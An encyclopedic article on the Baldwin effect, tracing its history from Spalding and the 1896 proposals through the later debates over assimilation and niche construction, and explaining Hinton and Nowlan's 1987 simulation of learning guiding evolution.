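# The Baldwin effect: how learning within a lifetime and evolution shape each other

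## The puzzle of learned habits that become instincts

The Baldwin effect is a proposed way for learning to alter the course of evolution. An animal that learns a useful habit does not pass it on through its genes, so its young are born without it. But the habit may keep the animal alive where it would otherwise have died. If its descendants also survive by using the habit, natural selection can gradually accumulate inherited tendencies that make it easier to learn, and eventually some descendants may perform it without learning it. The effect is named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, one of three people who published the idea in 1896. Few biologists now deny that the process could happen, but they still disagree about how often it does.

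The Baldwin effect answers the puzzle of why some instincts look like skills that an animal would have to learn by practice. The British experimenter Douglas Spalding described several such instincts in *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (1873, reprinted 1902). He put hoods over the heads of chicks before they had opened their eyes, kept them blind for one to three days, and then unhooded twenty of them, often on a table with a few insects on it. Many were following the insects with their eyes within two minutes. Within fifteen minutes they were pecking at specks smaller than the dot of an i, and they never missed by more than a hair's breadth.

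Young turkeys impressed Spalding even more. A turkey stalks a fly slowly, brings its head to within an inch or so, and then darts. A brood with no older turkey to copy had the whole technique, while a chick that spent months beside Spalding's own turkey never learned it. The technique seemed to Spalding to come from experience, but he could not believe that the birds had gained that experience themselves. The natural explanation in 1873 was that their ancestors had learned to hunt flies and passed the skill down. Biologists later rejected that explanation.

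### Why learning seemed to lead nowhere

An organism's genotype is its inherited genetic make-up. Its phenotype is the set of traits it has after growth and learning, including its behaviour. One genotype can produce different phenotypes in different surroundings, a capacity biologists call phenotypic plasticity. For example, a person who does heavy work grows thicker muscles than an identical twin who works at a desk. Learning is one form of plasticity. A trait is innate when an individual can develop it without learning it or meeting the cue that once induced it.

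Natural selection acts on phenotypes, because an animal's actual traits help it to live and breed. But selection changes a population over generations only to the extent that those traits depend on genotypes, since parents pass on their genotypes rather than the traits themselves. Biologists often picture this as a fitness landscape. All possible genotypes lie on a plane, with similar ones close together, and the height above each point represents the expected reproductive success of an animal with that genotype. Selection tends to move a population uphill.

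Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, is the direct transmission to offspring of what a parent acquired in its lifetime. It would add a second way for a species to evolve. Darwin also accepted it, as an aid to natural selection. The English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan recounts in *On Modification and Variation* (1896) that Darwin even proposed a mechanism, in which every cell of the body throws off minute particles that collect in the reproductive cells.

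The German zoologist August Weismann attacked this view in the 1880s. He argued that a fertilised egg gives rise to two kinds of cell. Some carry the germinal substance from which the next generation will come. The others build the rest of the body and contribute nothing to that substance. Learning changes the brain, which is made of the second kind, so a learned change could reach the offspring only by some indirect route. Weismann held that nobody had produced satisfactory evidence of one. Supporters of the Lamarckian theory of instinct began to recant, according to *The Science of Life*, J. Arthur Thomson's 1899 history of biology.

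If Weismann was right, animals do not inherit what their parents learned. The turkey's fly-catching instinct would have to evolve through selection of inborn variations alone. Critics of natural selection fairly objected that a slight variation, which provides only a small part of an instinct, may be too little to affect whether an animal survives.

### The proposal of 1896

Baldwin, Morgan and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn reached the same answer independently. The historian Gregory Radick relates in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900* that Morgan and Baldwin discovered that they agreed when both spoke at a meeting of the New York Academy of Sciences. All three granted that offspring do not inherit learned changes, but argued that these changes can still affect which inborn variations survive.

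Morgan called a bodily change acquired during life a "modification" and a difference that comes from the germ cells a "variation". He compared each heritable trait to a pendulum. In a population that suits its surroundings, selection keeps every pendulum's swing small, because any large departure does harm. If the surroundings change quickly, inborn variation cannot catch up in time, and the population dies out unless some of its members can adjust during their own lives, say by strengthening a bone through use. If they can, selection no longer checks the pendulum for that trait. Inborn variations towards a stronger bone assist the adjustment, while variations towards a weaker one hinder it and tend to disappear. After many generations of steady conditions, the strengthening has become hereditary.

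Baldwin called the process "organic selection", though he did not always mean the same thing by it. In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), he applied the phrase to the keeping of successful movements within one lifetime, as when a child learning to write makes many clumsy movements and retains the few that come close to the right shapes. A year later, in a short statement titled *Organic Selection* (1897), prepared in consultation with Morgan and Osborn, he defined it as the preservation and development of inborn variations that coincide with what individuals acquire. The modern term comes from this later definition, which describes evolution rather than learning.

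Baldwin also coined the term "social heredity" for the way the young take on the habits of their kind by imitation and instruction. He gave it two roles. It keeps young animals alive, so that selection has time to produce an instinct for the same act. But it can also make the instinct unnecessary, because young that can learn an act from their parents need not inherit it. Baldwin thought the second role had prevailed in humans, whose instincts had broken down to make room for learning. His theory therefore never implied that every useful habit must become an instinct. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect* (2003), says that the effect is not even central to Baldwin's own account of social heredity.

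### The mechanism in three steps

The name "Baldwin effect" and the standard outline both come from the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, writing in 1953. In the passage that Radick reproduces, Simpson divides the process into three steps, which may partly overlap in time:

1. Individuals respond to their environment in ways that help them survive but are not themselves hereditary.
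2. Genetic variants occur in the population that produce similar traits, or traits with the same sort of advantage.
3. Natural selection favours those variants, and they spread until the adaptation is hereditary.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a small island bird lives on soft berries until a blight kills the bushes. The only other winter food is a seed inside a woody pod, which a bird can't hammer open but can open by wedging its beak into the seam and twisting. No bird hatches knowing how to do this, but hungry birds peck at things in many ways, and some happen on the twist, get a seed, and do it again. Assume an average young bird takes forty days to learn the twist and can survive for about fifty on scraps and body fat. The birds that learn faster survive and breed. This is Simpson's first step, and no instinct has changed yet.

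In spring the survivors lay eggs. On Baldwin's account, the chicks inherit what their parents inherited, including the ability to learn, but none of the skill their parents gained by twisting pods all winter. They must fumble with the pods themselves, and they will do well at it, since the slowest learners left no young. As Morris (2014) points out in *Plasticity-Mediated Persistence in New and Changing Environments*, the offspring have inherited the plasticity that allowed their parents to acquire the skill, though an onlooker might conclude that the skill itself had been passed down. On the Lamarckian account, it would have been, because the winter's practice would have altered the parents' reproductive cells and the chicks would hatch with a little of the skill.

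The second step concerns small genetic differences. One bird has a slight inborn preference for poking at cracks over flat surfaces. Another tends to turn its head when its beak meets resistance. Such variants may have been in the population before the blight or may arise by mutation after it, but opening pods does not produce them. Neither tendency is enough to open a pod, so neither would save a bird that could not learn. In a bird that can learn, the preference for cracks shortens the trial and error from forty days to thirty.

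Baldwin's proposal explains how a tenth of an instinct can be useful. He wrote that intelligence supplements partial coordinations and makes them work, so an inborn tendency far too weak to succeed alone still helps an animal survive. If the birds could not learn, any without the complete instinct would starve, and the fitness landscape would be a flat plain with a single spike. Learning raises the fitness of birds with part of the instinct, most of all those with the least left to learn, which creates a slope around the spike that the population can climb.

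The third step is ordinary natural selection. Birds that need thirty days come through the winter in better condition than birds that need forty, and they leave more chicks, so the preference for cracks becomes common. Then the head-turning variant cuts the time to twenty days, and others reduce it further. Eventually a young bird may go straight for the seam of its first pod, even though no parent has passed on anything it learned.

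A learned habit can become an instinct this way only under certain conditions. Learning must have some drawback, such as taking time or sometimes failing. If every bird reliably learned the pod trick within an hour, a bird born knowing it would gain almost nothing, and selection would barely favour it. Morris makes the same point about imitation, arguing that instinct is most likely to replace it where the time spent learning is a serious burden. The pods must also stay much the same for many generations, and genetic variants that favour the instinct must arise. Genetically identical birds could keep learning the trick forever without coming closer to an instinct until mutation introduced differences, whereas Lamarckian inheritance would not need those differences to start.

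Morgan conceded that the instinct would look the same if parents transmitted their modifications directly, a little in each generation. A breeding experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Half the birds from one stock would practise on pods, and the chicks of both groups would be reared without them. A Lamarckian would expect the chicks of the practised parents to do better when they first met a pod. Baldwin, Morgan and Osborn would expect no difference after one generation, and an inherited difference only after selection had acted.

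### Who had it first, and was it new?

Spalding has some claim to priority. In his 1873 essay, a Robinson Crusoe teaches parrots to say "How do you do, sir?" and each year breeds from the birds that say it most often and with the best accent, until their descendants say it by instinct. In a natural version, flies become plentiful while other food grows scarce, and the turkeys that catch flies best survive in each generation. In both cases, learning and selection act on the same habit. But Spalding also believed that animals inherit what their parents learn, and he thought that experience probably added to the turkeys' instinct as well. The selection argument mattered in 1896 because its proponents denied such inheritance.

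In an 1894 lecture, Weismann came close to Morgan's idea when he considered how a deer's neck and skull could keep pace with ever heavier antlers. He suggested that each deer's body adjusts to the load as it grows, which gives selection time to improve the supporting parts. In his account the inborn change, heavier antlers, comes before the adjustment, whereas Morgan proposed that the adjustment comes first.

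The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell doubted that any of this was a discovery. In his *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, he objected that if the power to adjust is itself an inborn variation, biologists still have only chance variation and natural selection. This is a good reason to question the words "new factor" in Baldwin's title, but a much weaker objection to the mechanism, which requires no new force, only that learning alters which variations selection keeps.

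In *The limits of organic selection* (1897), Osborn denied that natural selection had created plasticity, which he took to be a basic property of living matter. He also pointed out that organic selection cannot explain the evolution of teeth. Use wears teeth down rather than improving them, yet fossil teeth show the same steady, directed evolution as parts of the body that do respond to use. Osborn nonetheless saw the hypothesis as a compromise in which Lamarckians and Darwinians conceded about equally. Morris rejects that description, and he is surely right about the mechanism, because plasticity keeps an important role but selection alone makes a trait hereditary.

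### Neglect and return

The Baldwin effect was proposed at a bad time. In 1900 three botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity in peas, and many biologists turned to counting how separate traits pass through crosses. The modern synthesis, which later joined Mendel's theory to Darwin's, treated selection mainly as a change in the frequencies of genotypes. By Radick's account, it mostly left out how animals develop, learn and make choices. Biologists also no longer needed a compromise with the Lamarckians once genetics had discredited their theory.

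A few leading biologists continued to discuss the Baldwin effect. Julian Huxley gave it a prominent place in his 1942 book on the modern synthesis. Simpson named the effect in a 1953 essay, but he judged that, while possible and perhaps real, it had no major consequences for evolutionary theory. Griffiths thinks he was probably correct. Ernst Mayr, another architect of the synthesis, rejected the idea altogether in 1963. Conrad Waddington worked on a related process, genetic assimilation, in which a trait once induced by the environment comes to develop without the inducing cue. His work also spent decades on the margins, as Pigliucci and Murren (2003) recount in *Genetic Assimilation and a Possible Evolutionary Paradox*.

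Interest in the Baldwin effect returned from outside biology, through a short simulation that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published in 1987. In it, learning guided evolution towards a solution. Yamauchi (2004), in *Baldwinian Accounts of Language Evolution*, dates the wide recognition of the effect from that paper, especially among researchers who hoped the effect would explain how humans came to have innate capacities for language. Modellers still argue over the simulation. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) disputes that it demonstrated the effect, but uses the same set-up to show a learned behaviour becoming innate.

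## What counts as a Baldwin effect and what does not

People who disagree about the Baldwin effect are often talking about different things. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, calls the name a misnomer, partly because it refers to a cluster of effects rather than one. At least four claims share the name, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Four claims under one name

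- The survival claim: when conditions change, some members of a population adjust during their own lives, which keeps the population going until selection can adapt it. Without that adjustment, the population would have died out.
- The speed claim: in a given environment, a population that learns evolves an inherited adaptation in fewer generations than an otherwise identical population that cannot learn. Some versions allow that it may take more.
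- The innateness claim: a trait that individuals once had to learn comes to develop without learning, partly because earlier generations learned it.
- The niche claim: a learned behaviour changes the conditions a population lives in, and so changes which genetic variants selection favours.

For the invented island birds, which had to learn to twist open woody pods after a blight, the survival claim could hold without the innateness claim. If the pods changed shape every few years, birds that could learn would survive, but later generations would still have to learn how to open the pods. Learning might even slow their evolution. According to Robinson and Dukas in *The influence of phenotypic modifications on evolution*, biologists assumed for much of the twentieth century that individual adjustments hold adaptation back by hiding genetic differences from selection.

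Suppose the berries never failed and the pods were just a richer food. The twist could still become an instinct, although nothing had threatened the birds with extinction. It could also become one without learning having sped up evolution. If a bird can open a pod by twisting or by prising, and an instinct for either would take equally long to evolve, learning to twist may only decide which instinct the birds end up with. Robinson and Dukas therefore treat the direction of evolution as a separate question from its rate. As for the niche claim, a learned habit could change the birds' genes without becoming any more innate itself. For example, litter from opened pods might attract hawks, and selection would then favour warier birds.

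In its broad sense, the Baldwin effect is any change that learning or other plasticity causes in the course or speed of genetic evolution, without the inheritance of acquired traits. All four claims fit this definition. Philosophers often prefer a narrower one. In *Social Learning and the Baldwin Effect*, Papineau says the effect occurs, if it ever does, when a trait becomes innate as a result of first being learned. Le objects in *Organic Selection and Social Heredity* that this narrow version is Simpson's rather than Baldwin's. Baldwin wrote in 1902 that organic selection puts a premium on plasticity, so he would probably have chosen the broad sense.

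### Neighbouring processes

Canalization, one of several terms that overlap with the Baldwin effect, is the buffering of a trait's development against disturbance. Human hands, for example, develop normally in a wide range of environments. Polikoff points out in *C. H. Waddington and Modern Evolutionary Theory* that the buffering also works against genetic disturbance, so a genetic change may leave the phenotype unchanged. Canalization describes how reliably a trait develops, whatever its history, so a trait can be canalized even if, like the growth of hands, it never had to be learned.

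In genetic assimilation, a trait that was induced by an environmental cue comes to develop without that cue. In Waddington's best-known experiment, the trait was a missing vein in the wings of fruit flies and the cue was heat. *The Baldwin Effect and Genetic Assimilation* (Crispo, 2007) defines genetic assimilation as selection acting on development until the induced trait is canalised.

Genetic accommodation is a wider term that covers any genetic change following the appearance of a new trait, whether the change makes the trait depend more on the environment or less. Assimilation is therefore one kind of accommodation, and Crispo considers accommodation a key part of the Baldwin effect too. The term can confuse readers of the early papers, because Baldwin used "accommodation" for an individual's own adjustment, such as growing a callus.

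Niche construction happens when organisms change their surroundings in ways that alter the selection acting on them. It need not involve learning. Australian eucalypt forests depend on frequent bushfires, and many features of the trees make bushfires more likely, as Griffiths notes in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*. He also finds niche construction in Baldwin's own work. To show how social heredity sets the direction of evolution, Baldwin used the example of the taboo on marriage between black and white people in the American South, whose effects he expected to be visible in fossils. In this example, a socially transmitted attitude affects the inheritance of characteristics quite different from the attitude itself.

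Lamarckian inheritance is easier to separate from the rest because it needs a mechanism that the others lack. Turney imagines a short-necked animal that stretches to reach leaves. For its offspring to inherit the stretched neck, something would have to work backwards from the altered body to the change in DNA that produces longer necks. The Baldwin effect doesn't need this step. In a 1909 passage that Radick quotes, Morgan called acquired changes the "foster-parents or nurses" of inherited variations rather than their parents.

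Biologists disagree most about the boundary between the Baldwin effect and genetic assimilation. Many writers use the names interchangeably. Crispo says this confuses two related theories, one about how plasticity affects survival in a new environment and one about how development becomes canalised. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, also distinguish the two, citing Crispo and Mary Jane West-Eberhard. They say genetic assimilation can use genetic variation already in the population, whereas the Baldwin effect as originally proposed requires a new gene or genes.

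This difference affects how quickly a trait can become innate. When useful variants already exist in a population but are each too rare to occur together in one individual, selection can combine them within a few generations. A population that needs a new mutation relies on its plasticity until one occurs.

But the age of a gene is an awkward way to tell the two processes apart, because a population could evolve an instinct from old variants at first and new mutations later, under the same kind of selection throughout. The 1896 proposals may not have required new genes either. In Morgan's pendulum analogy, inborn variation was present before conditions changed, and Robinson and Dukas's summary of the original theory allows either mutations or new combinations of genes. It seems better to separate the terms by their outcomes. Assimilation always leaves a trait less dependent on its cue, while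 a Baldwin effect in the broad sense may leave animals as plastic as before, or more so.

### Three hard cases

Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos Islands use twigs or cactus spines to probe branches for grubs. Papineau reports, from research by Tebbich and colleagues in 2001, that this behaviour is largely innate, although young birds still need a little trial and error during a short critical period. He then supposes that the finches' ancestors learned it from one another. If they did, the finches are an example of the Baldwin effect even in the narrow sense. But watching today's birds cannot confirm his supposition, because they might behave the same way even if no ancestor had learned the behaviour.

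The finches' need for practice also shows that innateness is a matter of degree. Papineau calls a trait innate to the extent that it develops reliably across many different environments. He doubts that selection will often remove the last bit of learning, since removing it brings little benefit once almost any normal upbringing provides that learning.

Adult milk digestion is a clearer case. Some human populations that kept cattle evolved the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, as adults. People had learned dairying, which made the genetic change advantageous, but nobody had learned to digest lactose. Papineau classes the case as niche construction and denies that it is a Baldwin effect, because the learned trait and the innate trait are different. In the broad sense it does qualify, since a learned practice changed the course of genetic evolution. Citing milk digestion as proof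 that learned habits turn into instincts confuses the niche claim with the innateness claim.

Repeated rubbing produces a callus, but this takes time, and Turney notes that it can be an advantage to be born with thick skin on the palms and soles. Suppose that an animal's distant ancestors developed thick soles only through use, but its young now hatch or are born with them. No learning took place, so the case falls outside a definition that mentions only learning. It may still be a Baldwin effect in the broad sense, which includes other kinds of plasticity.

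The evolution of inborn thick skin counts as a Baldwin effect only if the calluses contributed to it. Selection might have favoured inborn thickness from the start, with the calluses making no difference. Griffiths raises this problem in *The Baldwin effect and Genetic assimilation*, his reply to Papineau. Some songbirds must hear their species' song before they can sing it, while others need not, and one kind could evolve into the other. If selection first favoured the ability to learn the song and later, independently, favoured the ability to sing it without learning, those would be two ordinary cases of natural selection in a row. For the process to be anything more, the two must be linked.

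Papineau suggests a possible link for Waddington's flies, and the same reasoning applies to skin. Suppose thick skin requires both a growth signal and skin cells that respond strongly to it. Friction provides the signal, so selection for good calluses makes responsive skin common. After that, a single mutation that switches on the signal before birth is enough to produce thick soles. In the original population, the same result would have required two rare genetic changes in one animal.

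### Why would learning make any difference?

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology whose analysis Papineau follows, describes the innateness claim as a sequence in which a change in the environment makes a trait useful, some animals learn it and prosper, and selection then spreads genes that make it innate. He asks why the learning is needed, since selection should favour genes for a useful trait whether or not any animal has learned it. John Watkins argued in 1999 that the Baldwin effect is impossible for this reason. Animals that survive by learning a trait are no more likely than others to carry genes for the innate version, so he could not see how their survival would help those genes spread.

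One answer is that learning keeps a population alive long enough for selection to act, as the survival claim says. Godfrey-Smith and Papineau both doubt that this happens often. No new habit will save a population from an asteroid or from the felling of its forest. A shifting climate or a new predator may leave time to learn, but such changes rarely threaten the whole population so urgently that selection could not act without learning. This argument is good for learned behaviours but weaker for bodily adjustments such as heat tolerance, which can determine within days whether an organism survives.

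Papineau thinks genetic assimilation gives a better answer. He considers a behaviour that is useful only when all its parts are present. A finch, for example, must find a twig, grasp it and probe in the right places. For each part, one version of a gene makes it innate and another leaves it to be learned.

Suppose the behaviour has five parts, and an animal has an even chance of learning each part it lacks. An animal with no innate parts masters the whole behaviour one time in 32. With one innate part, it succeeds one time in 16, and with two, one time in eight. In general, if k of the n parts are innate and the chance of learning each of the others is q, the chance of success is q raised to the power n − k. Every innate part therefore improves the odds, even when the animal has to learn all the others. Without learning, q is zero, and an animal with four of the five parts does no better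 than an animal with none.

Watkins is right about any single gene. A gene that makes grasping innate is useful whether or not any finch has ever learned to grasp. But it is useful only because the finch can learn the remaining parts of the behavior. The full set of genes could not accumulate one by one if learning did not fill the gaps, so learning is a cause of the final instinct.

Papineau's other mechanism is niche construction, in which earlier learning changes what selection favours. Godfrey-Smith had proposed a version of it that Papineau calls "keeping up with the Joneses". Suppose there are only enough nuts for 90% of a population, and climbing trees to reach them takes a lot of effort to learn. While few animals climb, the others have a good chance of finding nuts on the ground. Once most have learned to climb, few nuts fall, and every animal must climb or starve. A gene for innate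 climbing, which was slightly useful before, is now very useful because most of the others have learned to climb.

Papineau argues that social learning, in which animals pick up behaviour from one another, matters more because it sets off both mechanisms at once. Herring gulls open clams by carrying them up and dropping them on hard ground. If a gull could hardly work this out alone but can learn it from other gulls, a gene that disposes a young gull to grasp clams gives it a head start, as in the assimilation model. But the gene is useful only where other gulls already drop clams, because otherwise the young gull would have no one to learn the rest from. The flock's habit is therefore part of the environment that selects for genes that make the habit innate.

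Social learning also greatly increases the number of behaviours that could become innate in this way. If animals learn from one another, a single discovery may be enough for assimilation to start, whereas if each must learn alone, many individuals must be able to learn the behaviour first. When each individual has a probability p of making the discovery, the probability that at least one of K individuals will make it is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a thousand gulls, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, that probability is 63%.

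If this argument is right, species that are good at social learning should have more complex innate behaviours, a surprising prediction that Papineau leaves to zoologists to check. But as Baldwin saw, good social learning also weakens the pressure to make anything innate. Papineau admits that the disadvantages and benefits of learning would dilute the correlation. Le goes further and argues that when animals transmit behaviour faithfully, they may evolve more plasticity, with no assimilation. Papineau's account of how an instinct could begin is convincing, but it would work best where animals can copy a behaviour only slowly or unreliably.

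### Mayr's three objections

Ernst Mayr rejected the Baldwin effect in 1963, objecting that its supporters discuss it in terms of an individual genotype, whereas selection acts on a population whose members differ in both genes and phenotypes. This is a fair criticism of any account in which identical animals survive by learning until the right mutation appears, but the effect does not depend on such an account. The biologist John Maynard Smith's 1987 definition, quoted by Santos and colleagues, starts from individuals that "vary genetically in their capacity to learn". In Papineau's model, gene variants likewise compete within a population, and this variation allows selection to begin.

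Mayr also thought that supporters paid too little attention to the genetic control of plasticity itself. This criticism applies to Osborn, who took plasticity to be a basic property of living matter, but not to Baldwin. According to Griffiths, Baldwin wrote in 1895 that the ability to learn new movements may be an inborn variation, and Robinson and Dukas credit him with the view that offspring can inherit the capacity to adjust. Genetic control of learning helps to explain the Baldwin effect rather than refuting it, because genes that speed up learning are among the first that selection would favour.

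Mayr's remaining objection was that the theory assumes rigid phenotypes are better than flexible ones. Rigid phenotypes are often worse, because an animal with a fixed behaviour may be stuck with it when conditions change. Papineau adds that fixing one behaviour might make an animal less able to learn others. But learning has disadvantages too. In Turney's example, an animal that avoids snakes by instinct does not risk being killed while learning to avoid them. The innateness claim requires only that rigidity be better in some cases, chiefly where the environment stays stable for a long time. Elsewhere, learned traits should stay learned, and Papineau allows for "reverse Baldwin effects", in which an innate trait comes to depend on learning.

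### How much does it matter?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for the Baldwin effect's importance in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. Real Sciences' *Evolution of consciousness* recounts how he imagines a plane of squares, each standing for a way of wiring a brain. One square is raised above its neighbours and represents a "Good Trick", a behaviour that gives its owner a large advantage. As in the island birds' landscape, learning surrounds this spike with a slope. Animals born with wiring close to the Good Trick will probably learn it, so selection moves the population towards the raised square, and the species reaches it sooner than one with fixed wiring would.

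Dennett calls the effect a crane, meaning a process that speeds up evolution but is itself a product of ordinary selection. Its opposite, a skyhook, would be a miracle. In *The Baldwin Effect* (2003), he recalls that in 1991 he thought the idea was little appreciated but no longer controversial. He was too optimistic, and Santos and colleagues report that several major evolution textbooks published after 2003 do not mention Baldwin.

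Sceptics such as Griffiths and the philosopher Stephen Downes accept that the processes behind the effect are possible. They object to giving these processes a special name, because every supposed Baldwin effect is a special case of either genetic assimilation or niche construction, both of which also occur without learning. Griffiths suspects that people still use the name partly because they like the idea of minds directing evolution. He says that intelligence has certainly influenced later evolution, but that plants also did so by adding oxygen to the air.

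Griffiths also denies that learned or social traits must become innate before they can matter to evolution. His example is fire ants. Some colonies have one large queen, and others have several small ones. If researchers move an egg from one type of colony to the other, the queen grows into her new colony's type and later founds a colony of that type. Chemical signals in the nest pass on the difference. The difference has lasted long enough for genes that affect the queens' growth to diverge between the two types, even though it never became genetic.

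Dennett can accept most of this, because a crane is ordinary selection by definition. Papineau accepts most of it too, but he thinks the name is useful for social learning, where assimilation and niche construction combine. The more serious disagreement is about how often the process has happened. Santos and colleagues see no clear evidence of it in nature, and they dismiss as wild some of the claims that psychologists and linguists have based on it. They ask for plausible case histories. Dennett's account cannot provide such histories, because it shows how learning could help a species find a Good Trick, but not how many real instincts began that way.

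Godfrey-Smith takes a middle position in *Between Baldwin Scepticism and Baldwin Boosterism*. He takes seriously the sceptics' question about what role learning plays. He doubts that the answer is often that learning gives a population time to evolve, but he accepts that assimilation and niche construction can each provide an answer. He also thinks that some of the most promising modern proposals have moved away from the original idea. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, for example, argues that once a few of our ancestors could communicate with symbols, the advantage was so great that it created strong selection for brains better suited to doing so. Deacon calls this a Baldwin effect, but Godfrey-Smith considers it much closer to niche construction, though potentially important.

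The label matters because the two mechanisms depend on different conditions. Assimilation works only if the genotypes of good learners are close to a genotype that makes the trait innate, and Yamauchi thinks this is extremely unlikely for something as complex as language. So he bases his theory of language evolution on niche construction, which he believes can avoid the problem.

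## Hinton and Nowlan's simulation and what it showed

In the simulation that revived interest in the Baldwin effect, Hinton and Nowlan (*How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, 1987) let genes and learning set exactly the same connections in a simple brain. An organism with little left to learn is therefore always genetically close to one with nothing to learn, so Yamauchi's worry that good learners may be genetically far from an organism with the innate trait cannot arise. Hinton and Nowlan admitted that the case was extreme and unrealistic, but chose it because it makes the arithmetic clear. Other researchers have disputed that arithmetic ever since.

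### The needle and the haystack

Each organism in the simulation has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent, which gives 2^20 (1,048,576) ways to wire the network. Only one of these helps the organism reproduce. An organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right.

Without learning, the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike, as in the example of the island birds. The population can find the right wiring only by chance, which Hinton and Nowlan compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

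One gene controls each connection and has three variants, or alleles, written 1, 0 and ?. Later accounts assume for simplicity that the right wiring has every connection present, so 1 is always correct and 0 is always wrong. The ? allele is plastic, meaning it leaves the connection as a switch for the organism to set by learning. The organism learns only by guessing, setting all its switches at random again and again until the whole network happens to be right.

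The full procedure, with the numbers that Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives for it, is short:

1. Create 1,000 organisms, choosing each gene at random: 1 with probability 0.25, 0 with probability 0.25 and ? with probability 0.5.
2. Let each organism make up to 1,000 guesses, stopping if it finds the right wiring.
3. Give each organism a fitness of 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of guesses it has left. An organism born with the right wiring scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1.
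4. Produce 1,000 offspring. For each, draw two parents with probability proportional to fitness, pick a random point along the string of genes, and copy the first parent's genes up to that point and the second parent's genes after it. This is one-point crossover.
5. Discard the parents and return to step 2. There is no mutation.

An organism with eighteen 1s and two ?s has two switches to set by guessing. Two switches have four possible settings, so it needs four guesses on average. That leaves 996 of its 1,000 guesses, for a score of about 19.92. If one of its 1s were a 0, no guess could succeed, and it would score 1.

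Successful parents pass on their question marks but not the switch settings they learned, so their offspring must start guessing again. Writing those settings into the genes would require working backward from the settings to the genes that would produce them, as in Turney's example of the stretched neck. Hinton and Nowlan thought this would be very hard to compute.

Learning nevertheless changes the fitness landscape. If an organism has no 0s and q plastic alleles, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^q, and its chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses is 1 − (1 − 1/2^q)^1000. The table shows this chance alongside the average fitness that Harvey calculated.

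| Plastic alleles (no 0s) | Chance of success | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.39 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.14 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |

Without learning, every fitness value below the top row would be 1. With learning, a wide zone of raised fitness surrounds the correct combination of switches. Hinton and Nowlan compared this to searching for a needle in a haystack with someone who tells you when you are getting close. Learning speed guides selection in the same way, because organisms with fewer switches to set by learning tend to finish sooner and leave more offspring.

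### How the population takes off

Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms start on this slope, because a single 0 makes the correct wiring impossible to learn. Each gene avoids being a 0 with probability 0.75, so all 20 avoid it with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.0032. Question marks, the plastic alleles, are twice as common as 1s, so an organism without 0s has about thirteen of them on average. With thirteen, it learns the wiring only 11% of the time.

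Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, estimated that about two organisms in 1,000 would succeed, but he assumed that each had ten plastic alleles. Harvey added up the exact probabilities and got an average of 0.56 per 1,000, so 57% of starting populations contain no successful organism. This only delays success, because crossover produces new combinations in every generation and one eventually succeeds.

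Suppose the first organism to succeed has ten plastic alleles. Its expected fitness is about 12, while almost every other organism has a fitness of 1, so it can expect to be a parent of about 24 of the next 1,000 organisms. Most of those offspring will inherit at least one 0 from their other parent. But three quarters of the other parent's genes are either correct or plastic, so on average nearly four of the 24 offspring have no 0s and can learn the wiring themselves.

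Belew found that the mix of alleles hardly changes at first and then changes very quickly. He traced the turning point to the first mating between two successful organisms, whose offspring cannot have any 0s. The generation in which this happens varies a lot from run to run, but the same sequence follows, in which the 0s disappear first and 1s begin to replace the question marks. The change comes early partly because the reward for success is large. When Harvey made the best fitness only twice the worst, instead of twenty times, the change was just as sharp but came at around generation 50 rather than between generations 5 and 15.

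Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports that the 0s disappear at about generation 20. By then the population has produced about 20,000 organisms, while a blind search would need around a million. Learning reduces the number of organisms needed but not the number of attempts, since 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each may try a million settings in one generation. Hinton and Nowlan thought this was a good trade because a guess takes much less time and energy than growing a new organism.

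### The question marks that stay

Plastic alleles persisted in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, although they should eventually disappear if the Baldwin effect turns learned traits into innate ones. Their graph levels off with plastic alleles, written as question marks, still making up about 45% of all alleles. Belew's version settled at about 30% and hardly changed up to generation 500. Harvey ran his version 20 times for 500 generations and ended with between 6% and 20%.

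Hinton and Nowlan explained that there is little selection pressure to remove the last few question marks, because an organism can set a few switches almost immediately. In the table, an organism with one plastic allele has an average fitness of 19.96, only 0.2% below the 20 of an organism with none. Going from ten plastic alleles to nine, by contrast, raises average fitness by nearly half.

Belew concluded that the question marks were still disappearing, only extremely slowly. Harvey showed that this is generally wrong, because the question mark becomes fixed at some positions, meaning that every member of the population carries it there. In 19 of his 20 runs, this had happened at one or more of the 20 positions by generation 500. Without mutation, a 1 could never return to those positions, so the fully innate wiring had become impossible.

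Harvey's explanation is hitch-hiking, in which an allele becomes common because it is inherited along with others that selection favours. Within about ten generations of the first successful organism's appearance, half or more of all the genes in the population typically descend from it. Selection favours its genes because none of them is a 0, but their accidental pattern of 1s and question marks spreads too.

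Genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next, can then fix the question mark at some positions. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 organisms carry a question mark at one position and have none left anywhere else. Chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 14 in a generation, while selection will reduce it by less than one. Over hundreds of generations, selection this weak could still make the 1 more likely to spread through the population, but hitch-hiking has often brought the question mark close to fixation before drift becomes the main influence.

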